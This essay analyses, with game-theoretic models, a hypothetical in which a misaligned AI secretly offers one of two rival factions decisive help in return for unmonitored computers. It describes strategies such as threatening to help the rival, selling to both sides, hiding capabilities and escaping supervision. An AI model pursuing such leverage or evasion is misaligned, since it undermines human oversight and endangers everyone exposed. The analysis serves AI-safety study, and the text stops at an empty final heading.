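# Secret offers from a misaligned AI to one of two rival factions

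## The situation: two rivals, one AI, and an agreement to limit what it is given

States, companies and political movements compete with one another, so an AI whose goals conflict with everyone's could still strike a bargain with one of them against another. Much writing about the loss of control over advanced AI instead pictures humanity as a single party facing an AI system. The secret side offer is a narrow version of the bargain with one rival against another. Two rivals have agreed to limit what either will give an AI in return for its help, and the AI privately offers one of them a deal that would break the agreement.

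Suppose A and B are neighbouring states of about equal strength with a long-standing territorial dispute. Both use the same capable AI system for military planning and weapons research. Both suspect that it has aims of its own, so staff in each country read its logs, approve its larger actions and can shut it down. A and B have agreed not to loosen this supervision. Then the AI approaches only A's leaders. It offers plans and designs that would settle the dispute within months. In return, it asks to run on a block of computers that nobody monitors, and asks A to tell no one.

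A and B are factions, which are human groups that compete with each other for power. They could be companies, political blocs or the parties to a civil war. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. "Pursues" need only mean that the AI acts as if it were trying to bring those goals about. A concession is anything a faction grants the AI in return for help, such as computing resources, permissions or lighter supervision. The concession at stake here is covert autonomy, which is freedom to act without supervision that one faction grants and hides from everyone else. The cap is the agreement between A and B that neither will exceed a set level of concessions. The side offer is the AI's private proposal to A. Help is decisive if it is large enough to settle the contest.

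This scenario is hypothetical. No AI system is known to have made such an offer to a human faction, and the argument about A and B rests on theory and analogy with bargains among people.

### Where the idea comes from

The scenario goes back to a 2023 podcast episode, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the researcher Carl Shulman about how an AI takeover might happen. Shulman spent much of the conversation on threats, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, and then turned to inducements. He supposed that misaligned AIs had gained control of the servers they run on. They could then copy out their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and offer their services to whoever was behind in the technology. If the United States and its allies led, the AIs might ask North Korea, Russia or China for physical infrastructure under the AIs' own control, such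 as server farms or robot factories. In return, they would provide technology that let that country catch up.

Shulman granted that trust would be a problem, but thought the AIs could ease it by providing some immediate benefits that the recipients could check. The AIs could also warn a faction that if it refused, the leading powers would pull further ahead or somebody else would accept. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to take the bargain. Shulman also pointed out that an AI needs fewer human allies as it makes each one stronger, and that a faction with such help might soon become too dangerous to attack. In this scenario, human factions carry out much of humanity's subjugation as each looks after its own position.

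The case of A and B differs from Shulman's in several ways. In Shulman's case, the AI has already escaped, and it makes offers to parties that are behind and have promised nobody anything. A and B are level and bound by a cap, and their AI still works under supervision. A also has less to do in return for the AI's help. Instead of building a server farm, it only has to stop watching machines it already owns, which is cheaper and probably easier to hide. Because A and B start level, a smaller amount of help may be enough to decide the contest.

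*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also briefly considers sharing power with a misaligned system. If people cannot correct the system, or are unwilling to make the sacrifices that correcting it would require, they might reach a compromise in which humans and the system each keep some power. Carlsmith thought that a world in that position would already be in dire trouble. He also doubted that the arrangement would last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its share and, because it was still present, opportunities to do so. He had in mind people who have run out of better options, whereas A would be compromising by choice, in secret, while it still had working controls. His doubt about stability still applies to A's bargain, because the AI would have incentives to seek more than the block of computers it first asked for.

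The nearest published story is in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from April 2025. A misaligned Chinese system called DeepCent-2 makes a secret, deniable offer to its American counterpart, Safer-4, without telling the people it works for. It doesn't care about China and will betray it for a share of the resources in space. The two systems agree on terms, and China gets a decoy treaty. But because the offer goes from one AI to another, no human leadership in the story has to decide whether to break a promise to a rival.

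### Why the AI would ask for autonomy

An AI that could seize power by itself would have little need of A, so the AIs with a reason to bargain are weaker. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes AIs that hide their goals from their developers, have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and expect more capable successors to replace them soon. It proposes that humans compensate such AIs for revealing their misalignment and no longer sabotaging safety work. It also lists what these AIs might do instead, including collaborating with spies, which is close to a side offer. A weak bargaining position could lead the same AI to cooperate with its developer or with its developer's enemies.

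The AI has reason to ask for unsupervised computers rather than money, because it can use them on the day it receives them. Under Redwood's own proposal for paying an AI, the developer donates to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, most of the money stays in escrow until society has passed safely through the transition to advanced AI, and the AI may spend it only in harmless ways. An AI that accepts has to rely on people keeping their word for years after it has lost any hold over them.

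A more general reason comes from *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later post on the same subject, which sorts possible payments by how freely the AI can spend them and how much long-term influence they bring. Unrestricted payments are worth more to most AIs than restricted ones, because they are useful for almost any goal. This applies the hypothesis at the centre of Carlsmith's report, that agents which plan strategically will tend to seek power as a means, whatever their ends are. Autonomy is an unusually good example of an unrestricted payment, because an unsupervised system may be able to earn or steal money and rent more computers, whereas a system with money and a supervisor can buy only what the supervisor allows.

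The taxonomy allows for exceptions that narrow the scenario. An AI that mainly wants something short-term, such as a high score in training, gains little from freedom. So does an AI that lacks the means to use its resources or expects people to confiscate them. A and B could openly satisfy the first kind with few resources. The side offer is a worry with AIs that have long-range goals and some chance of keeping and using their resources.

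For the humans, too, autonomy is an unusual thing to trade. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models exchange between people and an AI whose independence from them, θ, can vary. Exchange can keep humans above their baseline only while θ is below 1 − x, where x is the share of resources that just returns them to that baseline. If people need 30% of resources to be no worse off than before, θ has to stay below 0.7. Even below the threshold they may still lose, depending on the AI's bargaining power. Covert autonomy is not quite independence in this sense, since an unmonitored system still needs A's electricity, but it is a plausible route there. A concession that raises θ worsens the terms of every later exchange, which a payment in money need not do.

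### Why rivals who distrust each other would agree to a cap

Without an agreement, A switches off some monitoring and gets better war plans from the AI. B finds out and does the same. The balance between them is roughly unchanged, but the AI now works with less supervision in both countries, which puts both in more danger from it. They can therefore both prefer mutual restraint to mutual concessions to the AI, even while each wishes the other harm.

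Shulman made a similar point about the great powers. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China all have an interest in AI not overthrowing every human government, but each can argue that it must not fall behind, because a power left out of an AI-driven industrial expansion would be helpless against one that had been through it. He added that a country with a lead of a year or two has room to hold back, and that the pressure to take risks grows as the gap closes. Because A and B are level, they have the strongest reason to want a cap but very little room to keep to it.

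How much the rivals value restraint depends on how dangerous they think the AI is. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) offers a rough model of this, though it is about the conflict over AI replacing human workers and includes no bargaining AI. Two sides fight a series of battles, and each side's chance in a battle depends on its strength divided by the number of parts it has split into. Let s be the threat's strength divided by the defenders' combined strength. Against one opponent, united defenders have a 1/(1 + s) chance of winning. If they split into two equal parts, the chance becomes (1 + 2s)/(1 + 2s + 4s²).

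Against an opponent as strong as the two factions together (s = 1), the chances of winning are 50% united and 43% divided. Against one twice as strong, they are 33% and 24%. In the model, a member gains from joining forces if the improvement in the odds, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds what the member loses by joining, so at s = 2 unity is worth a little under a tenth of the prize. When s is below one half, division does slightly better, because the opponent has to beat the two factions one after the other. A cap is much less than a merger, and A and B would go on competing under it, so these figures are not estimates of its effect. The dependence on s seems right, however, because two factions that both regard the AI as a minor nuisance have no good reason to limit what they give it.

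*AI 2027* contains something like a cap. A committee of officials and executives who share control of one AI agrees that all members and their staff may read the logs of every conversation with it. This prevents members from secretly getting campaign advice when an election comes, and after some argument the committee gives both major parties equal access. A and B's cap applies to what they give the AI rather than what they get from it, but both arrangements depend on nobody having a private channel to the AI.

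### A cartel of buyers

Economists have long studied a similar problem in price cartels, where sellers agree to keep their prices up and one of them then secretly undercuts the rest to win their customers. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats it as well established that a member who can break such an agreement in secret earns more than one who conforms, and concludes that the agreement must be enforced.

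A and B are in effect a cartel of buyers. Both want the AI's help, and they have agreed to limit what they concede for it. One of them would breach the agreement by secretly conceding more, which the AI invites it to do. Two employers who agree to hold down wages are in the same position when a specialist they both need asks one of them for higher pay, on condition that the other never finds out.

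| | Price cartel | Cap on concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the agreement | Sellers | Buyers: factions A and B |
| Purpose | Keep the price up | Keep the price down |
| Price | Money for goods | Autonomy and other concessions for help |
| Breach | One seller secretly charges less | One faction secretly concedes more |
| Who proposes it | Usually the seller who cheats | The AI, which is outside the agreement |
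| Who is harmed | The other sellers | The rival, and anyone exposed to an unsupervised AI |

The last row matters when judging those who cheat. Cheating on a price cartel benefits the public, but a faction that breaks the cap imposes a risk on people who had no part in the deal, which economists call an externality.

Stigler's starting point still applies here. A breach benefits the side that commits it as long as it stays secret, so A and B have to police their agreement and cannot rely on having signed it. Stigler also observed that a cartel with weak enforcement cannot set its price far above the competitive one, because members would be too tempted to undercut it. Similarly, a poorly policed cap cannot limit the AI to much less than A and B would have conceded without a cap. Stigler also noted that customers often invent offers from rival sellers to get a better price. The AI can do the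 same by telling A that B is about to accept, whether or not that is true, and A cannot easily check with B without admitting that it has been listening to the AI.

The comparison also fails in other ways. A customer who gets cheap cement just wants cement and isn't trying to take over the cement industry, but the AI has aims of its own, and what it asks for in return for its help changes who holds power. The AI is also the only seller, so A and B cannot go elsewhere if they dislike its terms.

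The number of rounds also matters. Cartel members set prices repeatedly, and Stigler expected them to match a secret price cut once they discovered it, leaving the cheat with nothing more to gain. But a contest over territory or over who governs may be fought only once, and B can match A's concession only if it learns of the deal before the AI's help has become decisive.

Finally, no court would enforce the bargain. Antitrust law also stops courts from enforcing a price cartel, but a cartel member who cheats sells to his customer under an ordinary contract, and a buyer who has paid for cement can sue for it. AIs are not legal persons, as Redwood Research points out, so an AI cannot itself sue over a broken promise. The post's remedy is the foundation already described, whose trustees can make contracts on the AI's behalf. But Redwood wants the foundation to be widely known, so that AIs learn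 of it and find it credible, and A could hardly use it for a deal it has to hide from B.

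## Why one faction could gain by accepting in secret

Whether A gains by accepting the AI's offer depends on how much the help improves A's chances, how likely B is to find out while it can still respond, and what A risks by freeing the AI. A short calculation with illustrative numbers combines these factors. It assumes that A's leaders expect the AI to provide the help it promises, though they may have good reason to doubt that it will.

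### The acceptance threshold

Under the cap, A and B each win the contest with probability 1/2. If A takes the deal and it stays secret until the AI's help is decisive, A wins with probability q. B discovers the deal in time with probability d, and A's chance of winning then falls to r. It seems reasonable to put r below 1/2, because B could strike first, make its own deal with the AI or turn other countries against A. The prize is the difference for A between winning the contest and losing it, and k is A's expected loss from freeing the AI, as a share of that prize. If A's leaders see a 5% chance that the AI turns on them, and think the harm would be twice as large as the prize, then k is 0.1.

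A gains by accepting if

(1 − d)q + dr − k > 1/2.

Rearranging this gives d*, the probability of detection at which A is indifferent:

d* = (q − 1/2 − k)/(q − r).

With q = 0.9, r = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, so A gains by accepting if B has less than a 50% chance of finding out in time. If d is 0.2, for example, the deal is worth 0.68 of the prize to A, compared with 0.5 under the cap.

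| Case | q | r | k | A accepts if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Exposure means certain defeat | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Exposure only restores parity | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Weaker help | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| More dangerous AI | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Still more dangerous AI | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 (never accepts) |

Harsher retaliation deters A less than danger from the AI itself does. Even if exposure made A's defeat certain, A would still gain by accepting whenever d was below a third. Retaliation can lower that threshold further only if it leaves A worse off than losing the contest would, as a devastating war might. When k reaches 0.4, the danger from the AI cancels the whole advantage of accepting, even if B has no chance of finding out.

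In the formula, A loses the full k even when B discovers the deal early. But exposure might lead A to put the AI back under supervision, which would spare A part of that loss. If exposure removed k entirely, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. So a reliable way to regain control of the AI, though desirable for other reasons, makes the gamble somewhat more attractive.

### If both sides accept

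B can do the same calculation. Suppose that both deals would stay hidden, that the AI will help both sides, and that its help to one cancels its help to the other. The table gives the value of each outcome as a share of the prize, with A's figure first.

| | B keeps to the cap | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the cap** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| **A accepts** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If B keeps to the cap, A gets 0.8 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 0.4 by accepting and 0.1 by refusing. A therefore does better by accepting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. When both accept, each still has an even chance of winning but loses 0.1 from freeing the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Only the AI gains, because it now has unsupervised computers in two countries.

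The table leaves out the harm that B's unsupervised AI might do to A. Including that harm would make mutual acceptance worse, but it would give A no extra reason to refuse its own deal if A would suffer the harm either way.

### Why the threat of punishment may fail

Many price cartels last for years despite a similar temptation. The usual explanation is that members deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later.

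The standard condition for this to work compares three payoffs per round. R is what each side gets when both cooperate, T is what a side gets by cheating while the other cooperates, and P is what each gets once cooperation has broken down. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side puts on the next round relative to the present one. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating once and then facing punishment forever is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if

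δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If A and B fought a fresh contest every year, with the payoffs in the table, T would be 0.8, R 0.5 and P 0.4. They could keep to the cap if δ were at least 0.75, meaning that each valued next year's outcome at least three quarters as much as this year's. Most governments could meet that requirement without much difficulty.

But the condition assumes that B is still able to punish A next year. Suppose instead that there is a probability e that the AI's help eliminates B as a rival, after which A goes on receiving 0.8 every year. The condition becomes

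δ ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − e)(T − P)].

If e is 0.1, δ has to be at least 0.83. Once e passes 0.25, the required δ is greater than 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Making the parties care more about the future, the usual remedy, no longer works because a patient faction also puts more value on a permanent victory. If the help is fully decisive (e = 1), B can never punish a deal that has succeeded, so the only deterrent left is the risk of detection before it succeeds.

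Slower help gives B longer to notice. If B has a 5% chance of discovering the deal in any month and the help takes a year to become decisive, B has a 46% chance of discovering it by then, just under the starting threshold of 50%. If the help takes 18 months, that chance rises to 60%, and A should refuse.

A is also easier to deter when the AI can offer only partial help. If the AI can only raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, the deal isn't worth a loss of 0.1 even when detection is impossible, and B will probably survive to retaliate. The AI could respond by asking for less. With q = 0.55, r = 0.45 and k = 0.01, A gains by accepting if d is below 0.4. A series of small deals might therefore weaken a cap, but ordinary cartel discipline deals best with small breaches, since B can match each one when it finds out.

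### How the rivalry strengthens the AI's position

So far, A has assumed that if it refuses, the AI will give up and the factions will stay at parity. The help is then worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to A, ignoring detection and before subtracting k. If A instead believes that the AI will make B the same offer and that B will accept, refusing leaves A with a 0.1 chance of winning, so the help is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A's chance of winning with the help is still 0.9, but A would give up twice as much to get it.

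The danger from the AI also becomes a much weaker reason for A to refuse, because A is exposed to that danger anyway if B frees the AI. If the AI would be equally dangerous to A on either faction's computers, k appears on both sides of A's comparison and cancels out.

Economists call bargains of this kind contracting with externalities. In a paper of that title, Segal (1999) modelled one party, the principal, who deals with several others, the agents, when each agent's payoff depends on the principal's deals with the rest. An agent accepts an offer if it does at least as well as it would by refusing while everyone else accepts. The principal's profit is the total surplus of all the parties minus what the agents could get by refusing, so the principal can gain by making refusal worse as well as by making a more valuable offer.

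Segal found that when deals harm the agents who stay out, and the principal commits publicly to its offers, the principal tends to make more deals than would be best for the parties as a group. He proved this for cases where the total surplus depends only on the overall amount of trade and all agents trade in the same units. One of his examples is a corporate raider who would run a firm worse than its present managers. Each shareholder who sells brings the raider closer to control and lowers the value of the remaining shares. Another example is selling votes to someone who will use them to carry out a harmful policy.

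Segal's principal can do better still by making each agent's deal depend on the others' replies. Its best plan is then to threaten any agent who refuses with the harshest outcome available. When deals harm outsiders, that means trading as much as possible with all the other agents. The equivalent threat to A is that the AI will give B unlimited help if A refuses. Segal showed that this plan leads to an efficient outcome, meaning one that maximises the total gain, counting the principal's gain as much as anyone else's. An outcome can therefore be efficient because a misaligned AI gains from it, even if the factions lose.

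Segal found that when there are many agents, and each has a small chance of failing to respond, the principal can no longer make each agent's answer decisive. Here there are only two factions, so A can easily believe that its refusal will change what the AI does for B.

### Selling a weapon, or being paid not to

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied a closer parallel. In their model, a seller has a single indivisible good. Each buyer values owning it and suffers a loss if another buyer gets it, and the loss can depend on which buyer that is. Buyers cannot avoid this loss by staying away from the sale. In the simplest version, the seller knows these values and losses and can commit to a selling procedure.

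The seller earns the most by threatening that if a buyer refuses to take part, the good will go to the rival that buyer fears most. Every buyer then does better by taking part, whatever the others do, and the seller can collect money even from buyers who don't get the good. If every buyer would cause more total harm by owning the good than the good is worth to that buyer, the seller does best by selling to nobody and charging each buyer an amount equal to the worst loss that buyer fears.

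The example behind the title is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. Neither Russia nor the United States had much use for them, but both worried that the weapons or their nuclear material would end up elsewhere. Ukraine agreed to disarm. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and Russia reportedly cancelled debts worth around $900 million. The case illustrates the model but doesn't test it well, because Ukraine had other reasons to disarm, including the cost of keeping a working arsenal, which one estimate put above $5 billion a year.

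In this model, a profit-seeking AI might do better by charging both A and B for its neutrality than by helping one of them. The AI's help is worth 0.4 to the side that gets it and leaves the other side 0.4 worse off. The AI could sell its help to A for up to 0.8, or it could help neither and charge each side 0.4, which also comes to 0.8. Any further harm to the losing side, such as war damage, makes neutrality the more profitable choice.

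The model does not fit this case perfectly, because its buyers pay in money, and one buyer's payment does not harm another. If A gives the AI autonomy in exchange for help, that autonomy itself endangers B. To stay neutral, the AI would also have to keep its word to both sides indefinitely, whereas decisive help to one side settles the matter once.

The seller in this model can work with incomplete information about the buyers. Jehiel and colleagues studied a case with two buyers who each know privately how much they value the good and how much harm they would do with it, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The seller should sell only if one of the buyers values the good at more than 3/4, whereas the threshold would be 1/2 if no harm were involved. A buyer who values it at less than 3/4 has no chance of getting it but still pays 3/8, because refusing would hand the good to its rival. An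 AI with only a rough idea of how much A and B want to win could likewise use their fear of each other.

The model's implications for boycotts are directly relevant to the cap. If all the buyers refuse to take part, they all do better than under the seller's procedure, because nobody pays and nobody gets the good. But the seller can then break the boycott by offering the good to a single buyer for slightly less than it is worth to that buyer, who gains a little by accepting.

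That result depends on buyers being unable to pay each other. If they can, Jehiel and colleagues found that some agreement that includes payments between buyers leaves its members better off than the seller's procedure does, unless one buyer values the good very highly. But a seller who can anticipate the agreement can design terms that tempt a member to leave it. B could in principle pay A to turn the AI down, but B cannot see the AI's offers, so A could take both the payment and the deal. Jehiel and colleagues similarly doubted that the United States could make a credible agreement to pay potential buyers of nuclear material not to buy it.

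### What secrecy costs the AI

The threat to help B works only if A believes it, and the AI cannot easily prove what it is doing with B while keeping both deals secret. Segal also analysed private offers, where each agent sees only its own. He assumed passive beliefs, meaning that an agent who receives an unexpected offer still believes the others received the offers it originally expected them to get. Under that assumption, the principal never does better than with public commitments and may do worse.

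Secrecy is a particular problem for divide and conquer, a strategy in which the principal wins over some agents with generous terms so that the others will then accept poor ones. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* describes a scheme in which the principal ranks the agents and makes offers that bring them in one after another, starting with an agent who will accept regardless of what the others do.

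An example shows when the AI would need this strategy. Suppose the AI is so dangerous that each side loses 0.45 of the prize if either of them frees it, and a further 0.05 if both do. If B refuses, A gets 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses. But if B accepts, A gets nothing by accepting and −0.35 by refusing, so it accepts. The cap holds as long as each side expects the other to keep to it. The AI can break it by offering B slightly better terms, such as asking for a little less freedom, so that B accepts whatever A does. Once A learns of this, it accepts too, and both end up far worse off than under the cap.

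The last step requires A to learn of B's deal. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when the principal's offers are public, but not when they are private and the agents hold passive beliefs. If A still assumes that B has refused, the AI gains nothing from A by offering B generous terms. So the AI must choose between keeping B's deal secret and using it to put pressure on A.

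This limits the argument for secret offers only in some cases. In the earlier table, each side gains by accepting regardless of what the other does, so the AI doesn't need to divide and conquer. Segal showed that public and private offers lead to the same result when other agents' deals harm an agent equally whether or not it has a deal of its own. The table has this property, since B's acceptance lowers A's payoff by 0.4 in either case. Secrecy weakens the AI mainly when freeing it is so dangerous that A would refuse unless it expected B to accept.

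Passive beliefs may also be the wrong assumption for A's leaders. They may not know that the AI is willing to bargain until it approaches them, and they would then naturally infer that it has approached B too, or soon will. Segal adopted passive beliefs because allowing any beliefs makes an enormous number of outcomes possible. Segal and Whinston (2003), in *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities*, later found limits on the possible outcomes without restricting what agents believe, by letting the principal offer menus of contracts from which it later chooses. But we can't infer from such general limits what two suspicious governments would believe, and how much A will concede depends heavily on those beliefs.

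The rules are also an assumption. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined how outcomes change when the principal cannot steer agents towards its preferred equilibrium or offer them different terms. Both restrictions would matter to A and B, since a side offer is a term that only one of them receives. But A and B would have to enforce these restrictions on the AI, which would require the same monitoring as the cap.

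Unlike the buyers in these models, A can also refuse the offer and tell B about it. If B believes the warning and both sides tighten their supervision, A keeps its even chance of winning and the AI's threat to go to B loses its force. But B may suspect that A is trying to trick it into shutting down a useful system, especially if A has deceived it before. A's leaders may also not want to reveal that their own AI is misaligned.

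### When the deal stops paying

Patel hoped that even China or Russia would not be foolish enough to take such a bargain, though he could imagine ways for an AI to get around their caution, such as posing as a human group. In these terms, he was hoping that k is large and that leaders know it. With q = 0.9, r = 0.3 and d = 0.2, A gains by accepting only if k is below 0.28. If A's leaders think they would lose ten times the value of the prize in an AI takeover, they should refuse if they think the chance of a takeover is above 2.8%. This seems a strong objection when the contest is over a strip of territory. It is weaker when the losers expect to be killed or conquered, because the prize is then almost everything they have, and they can't lose ten times as much in a takeover.

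Leaders might also count the harm to other people. Somebody who cares as much about B as about A sees no net benefit in A's winning, because B loses whatever A gains. That leaves only the danger from the AI, so they would never have reason to accept. Few leaders are so impartial, and many sincerely believe that the world would be better off if their side won. But even a small concern for outsiders can be enough to make leaders refuse. In the case just described, with k at 0.1, A's net gain is 0.18 of the prize. If the expected harm to everyone outside A is 1.8 times the prize, leaders will refuse if they give that harm more than a tenth of the weight they give A's own gains and losses.

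Both objections weaken if A expects B to accept, because A then expects the harm to happen anyway. A well-meaning leader of A might even conclude that the AI would do less damage working with A than with B, and B's leaders can reason the same way.

They also depend on both sides judging the danger correctly. Suppose the true k is high enough that neither side should accept, but each independently has a 30% chance of underestimating it badly enough to do so. The chance that at least one accepts is then 51%. The AI has a strong incentive to encourage this mistake, and it can approach whichever side seems more likely to make it. A faction that overestimates k doesn't offset this risk, because it can't stop the other from accepting.

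### Which side is likelier to accept

A losing side seems more likely to accept. Suppose B's chance of winning under the cap is only 0.3, the AI's help would raise it to 0.9, and exposure would lower it to 0.2. With k still at 0.1, B accepts whenever d is below 0.71. A's chance is 0.7, which help would also raise to 0.9 and exposure would lower to 0.5, so A accepts only if d is below 0.25. B's leaders may also care less about the danger from the AI if they already expect to lose their country.

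The lagging powers in Shulman's scenario are in this position. In the interview with Patel, he compared an AI's human allies to the peoples who joined the Spanish against the Aztec empire. Most of the fighters who overthrew the empire were locals who resented its rule, and the Spanish gradually subjugated those allies too. The comparison makes it plausible that a weaker party would accept a dangerous ally, but it is little evidence of how often this happens, and the local allies may not have known what kind of power they were dealing with.

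The argument changes if the AI threatens to help a side's rival if that side refuses. Each side then has a 0.9 chance of winning if it accepts and a 0.1 chance if it refuses, so the help is worth 0.8 to either one. The threat raises the value of the help from 0.6 to 0.8 for the losing side, but from 0.2 to 0.8 for the leading side. The leading side has more to lose if its rival accepts, so it may be easier to frighten.

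A losing faction has a stronger motive to accept, but it isn't necessarily the more likely partner. It may be less able to use the help. If it lacks the factories to build what the AI designs, its chance of winning might rise only to 0.6, which brings its threshold back down to 0.5. An AI that wants computers may also prefer the faction that has more of them.

A faction with a short time horizon should also be more likely to accept, as long as the help comes before the harm. Park and Tegmark's model of divided defenders includes a similar effect. Members who discount the future heavily are less willing to unite, because uniting requires sacrifices now and the benefits of victory come later. In their formula, a yearly benefit b that lasts indefinitely is worth b/(eʳ − 1) today, where r here is the discount rate and e is the base of natural logarithms. That is about 19.5 years' worth of benefits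 at a rate of 5%, and about 3.5 years' worth at 25%.

Suppose A gets the help within months, and the danger from the AI arrives after ten years, when A would lose 0.3 of the prize. Leaders who discount the future at 5% a year treat this as a loss of about 0.18 today, and leaders who discount it at 25% treat it as a loss of about 0.02. With the original q and r, the patient leaders accept if d is below 0.36, and the impatient ones accept if d is below 0.63. A leader who expects to lose office next year may be even more impatient.

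But if the help takes three years to become decisive, that same leader may be gone by then, and would be risking exposure now for a successor's victory. If the freed AI becomes dangerous within months, the harm comes soon enough to matter even to a leader who heavily discounts the future. Impatience makes a leader more likely to accept only when the AI can help quickly and the danger it poses seems distant, which is also how an AI seeking a deal would want to present itself.

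## Why either side would trust a secret deal

The calculations so far are based on the AI delivering what it promised. A has no good reason to expect this, and the AI has no better reason to expect A to keep its side of the deal. No court would enforce the deal, and because A must hide it from everyone, there are no outside witnesses, so either side could break it without harming its reputation.

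Most ideas for making human promises credible to an AI depend on publicity. Besides its proposed foundation, Redwood Research suggests that people build up a record of paying AIs what they are owed and publish documents about it. Redwood's proposals and the later taxonomy of barriers to trade with early AIs both concern open deals that lower the risk of an AI takeover. A's leaders could use very few of these methods, but they would face most of the same difficulties, as well as some that arise only from secrecy.

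### Selling the same help twice

A cannot know whether the AI is making B the same offer. Economists have studied this problem in ordinary supply contracts. Suppose a mill is the only source of flour for two competing bakeries, and the bread from one sack sells for 12 minus the total number of sacks the bakeries use. If there are no other costs, the bread earns the most, 36, when the bakeries use six sacks in total. So the mill would like to sell each bakery three sacks for 18.

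But once the second bakery has paid, the mill and the first bakery can profit at its expense. If the mill secretly sells the first bakery 4.5 sacks, the price falls to 4.5 and the first bakery takes in 20.25, so the mill can charge it more than 18. The second bakery, which paid 18 for its flour, takes in only 13.5. Bakers who foresee this won't pay 18. If each assumes that the mill will sell the other whatever amount earns the mill and that other bakery the most, each buys four sacks and pays 16. The mill then earns 32 instead of 36 because neither bakery trusts it to limit its sales.

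Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole analysed this opportunism problem in 1990. *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994) studied a supplier that can renegotiate one firm's contract at the expense of a competitor. The supplier would benefit from committing publicly to all its contracts from the start. McAfee and Schwartz showed that nondiscrimination clauses, which promise each buyer terms as good as its rivals get, generally don't solve the problem. Such a clause would be even less useful to A, because it would entitle A to the same help as B, and equal help gives neither side an advantage. A needs the AI to help nobody else, and A has no way to check whether the AI is doing so.

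The second bakery loses a quarter of its takings to the mill's double dealing, but A would lose the whole benefit of its deal. If the AI also helps B, A's chance of winning falls from 0.9 back to 0.5, and A has still freed the AI. Leaving detection aside, the deal is then worth 0.4 of the prize to A, down from 0.8 and less than the 0.5 A would get under the cap. Let m be the probability that the AI also helps B once A has accepted. A gains only if 0.8 − 0.4m is more than 0.5, so m must be below 0.75. If there is also a 20% chance that B finds out in time, m must be below about 0.56.

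The AI has strong reasons to sell to both sides. It can copy a weapon design for a second buyer with almost no extra work. Dealing with both sides would get it unsupervised computers in two countries, and two evenly matched rivals would go on needing its help. It could even sell B the countermeasures to a weapon it had designed for A. Human outsiders have played both sides too, as Hernán Cortés did with the Aztec ruler and the towns that resented his rule. But each approach creates another chance of exposure, and an AI that wants a strong protector may prefer one clear winner.

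However, suspicion doesn't always lead A to refuse. The limit on m assumes that the cap survives if A says no. If A expects the AI to help B anyway, A still does better by accepting. So even if neither side trusts the AI to deal with it exclusively, and the AI therefore can't credibly promise victory, it can still offer each side protection against the help it would give the other.

### Keeping the AI within its terms

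A also has to believe that the AI will stay on the block of computers it asked for. The AI has reason to stay if the block is worth more to it than the chance of getting something better. Suppose that breaking out would give it ten times as much, and that a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. The AI would then gain on average by trying if its chance of success were above 10%. A will find it hard to estimate that chance because it has agreed not to look at what the AI does on the block.

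Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory of war between states to conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability. One cause of war in that theory is a commitment problem. A party growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones later. The problem is especially hard when the bargain itself shifts power, as when two states negotiate over high ground that would give either a decisive military advantage. Goldstein's examples for AI are bargains over an off-switch and over the right to self-improvement. Covert autonomy involves both, since an AI that nobody watches can improve itself and prepare for attempts to turn it off.

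Goldstein also draws on Thomas Schelling's observation that enemies find it easier to respect a limit at a conspicuous place, such as a coastline. A sealed building with no outside connection would be such a limit, but a tenth of a data centre's capacity would not, because there is no obvious boundary between a tenth and an eighth. The AI would presumably prefer the share of the data centre, since a sealed building offers it much less.

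*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models the commitment problem over two periods. After the first period, people can either halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI, which keeps the existing terms, or let it go ahead and bargain again later. They halt if they expect worse terms later, which can happen even when some later division would leave both sides better off, because the AI can't commit to that division in advance. A device that bound the AI would solve the problem, but it would have to keep working on an AI that might eventually outthink whoever enforces it, so people should build it while they still have leverage. A has leverage on the day of the offer, but designing and testing such a device would probably take many engineers, and A can't tell them what it is for.

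The same model implies that capable AIs may hide their abilities. If people would halt an AI they knew was highly capable, the AI gains by seeming weaker, provided that hiding is easy and detection is unlikely. This applies to well-meaning AIs as well as misaligned ones. An AI making a side offer has a harder task, because it must seem capable enough to defeat B but too weak to escape from a data centre. Good evidence that its help is real should therefore raise A's estimate of k, the loss A expects from freeing the AI.

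### Whether A would pay

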